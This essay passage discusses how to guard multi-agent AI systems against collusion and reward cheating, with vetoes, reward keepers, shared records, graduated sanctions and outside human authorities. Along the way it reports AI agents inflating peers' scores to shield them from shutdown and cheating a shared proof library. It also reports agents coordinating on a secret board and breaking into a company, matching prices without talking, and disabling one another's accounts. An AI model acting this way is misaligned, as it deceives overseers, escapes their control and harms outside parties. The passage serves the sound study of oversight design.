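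Discussion doesn't reliably correct a mistaken majority. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts held by individual members showed that the other was right. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, while groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and groups on other models only 17 to 36 per cent. In a bargaining experiment, Han and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to abandon their assigned position when their side was heavily outnumbered. If only one judge noticed the tape on the lens, it might fail to persuade the others or might give way to them.

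A veto would protect that judge. If five independent judges each wrongly approved 10 per cent of bad changes, and all five had to approve a change, only one bad change in 100,000 would pass. But if each judge also wrongly rejected 10 per cent of good changes, only 59 per cent of good changes would pass. Losing that many good changes seems acceptable for changes to the reward system, which should be rare, but not for everyday work.

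Judges may also be lenient with one another. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that all seven models in one experiment tried to protect peers from shutdown, including by inflating a peer's scores. Critics mentioned in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) think this may reflect how the researchers built the experiment.

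### Keepers, records and sanctions

Developers have tried few of the designs for protecting a group, and have tried some of those only in part.

| Design | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|
| A reward keeper that gains nothing from the reward | In part: an AI reviewer in one of Vaid's experiments |
| A shared record that every member can see | Tried in the DeepMind study |
| Members built differently | Common for monitors, but seldom with different model families |
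| Graduated sanctions | Proposed by the DeepMind researchers |
| An outside human authority | In part: the DeepMind agents could complain, but nobody was reading |

A reward keeper would decide what the other members earn but would itself receive either nothing or a fixed amount. In the Stanford and Georgia Tech experiment, each judge instead received a share of the bonus from its verdicts. A keeper whose reward doesn't depend on its verdicts has no reason to approve a shortcut, but also no reason to look hard for one. The other members can still deceive it, and its refusals may not stop them from trying shortcuts. In Vaid's experiment, the AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution, yet 59 of the 172 working agents still broke the rule.

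**A visible record.** The DeepMind library made cheating easy to copy, but it also let the whistleblowers find it. The agents studied by Han and colleagues could also see everything the others had done, which spread collusion when it worked and discouraged it when it failed. Whether a shortcut spreads therefore depends on whether members see it succeed. If the library had marked a proof as disputed as soon as one agent objected, later readers would have seen a disputed method instead of one the grader had accepted. Nobody in the DeepMind study could mark proofs this way, but Vaid's finding that warnings limit the spread suggests it would help.

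Closing the channels altogether would probably be worse. The DeepMind researchers quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and recommend channels that people can monitor and audit. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated on a secret message board and eventually broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of the agents tried to report it. Agents can also collude without conversing. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers and removed every direct channel between them, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

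**Graduated sanctions.** The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities look after a *commons*, a resource that many people share, such as a fishery or a pasture. The DeepMind researchers treat the shared library as a commons, which false proofs pollute for everyone. As The Next Web summarises their argument, a commons needs rules, graduated sanctions and a way for members to make the rules themselves. Graduated sanctions start light and get heavier with each repeat offence. An agent might lose credit for the conjecture after its first false proof, the right to add to the library after its second, and its place in the group after its third.

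A light first penalty does little harm if the judges are wrong, which is an advantage when they often make mistakes. But the approach assumes that offenders will still exist when the next penalty is due. Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose, and that an operator can copy or repurpose an agent at will. The DeepMind cheats also took more than one conjecture a minute, so if each ruling had needed ten minutes, they would have finished before the third ruling. The penalty must also be one the offender can't undo. A fine won't deter an agent that controls its own reward, though losing access to the machine might. In a group with a shared reward, the penalty must fall on the offender alone, or whistleblowers will be punished for speaking up.

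Members with the power to punish can misuse it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to translate the same program into three different programming languages, at first without knowing that the others were there. They quickly assumed sabotage, disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's processes. With two older models, most runs ended by force or were never settled, while 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a simulation by the start-up Emergence in which agents believed false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. This is a company's account of its own demonstration, but it illustrates why a group should not be able to expel a member based only on an accusation.

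**An outside authority.** People outside the group could hear complaints and settle disputes, since they have no share in its reward. They could not have read every message fast enough to keep up with the DeepMind cheats, but an automatic rule could give them time, for example by freezing the library and all credit once ten agents have complained. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of filing a mistaken complaint during a run. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million, while a trigger of three complaints would stop about 8 per cent of runs by mistake. If half of the DeepMind whistleblowers had complained early enough, they would have set off the ten-complaint trigger.

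However, copies of one model might all misread the same harmless event, so the true rate of false alarms would be higher. Agents could also complain falsely to hold up a rival, or learn to keep quiet if every freeze lowered their own reward. To keep members from staying quiet, the organisers could give them their normal reward during a freeze. If the group shares a reward, the organisers would also have to make sure that an honest complaint never leaves a member worse off than silence, even when the complaint cancels reward the whole group has already received.
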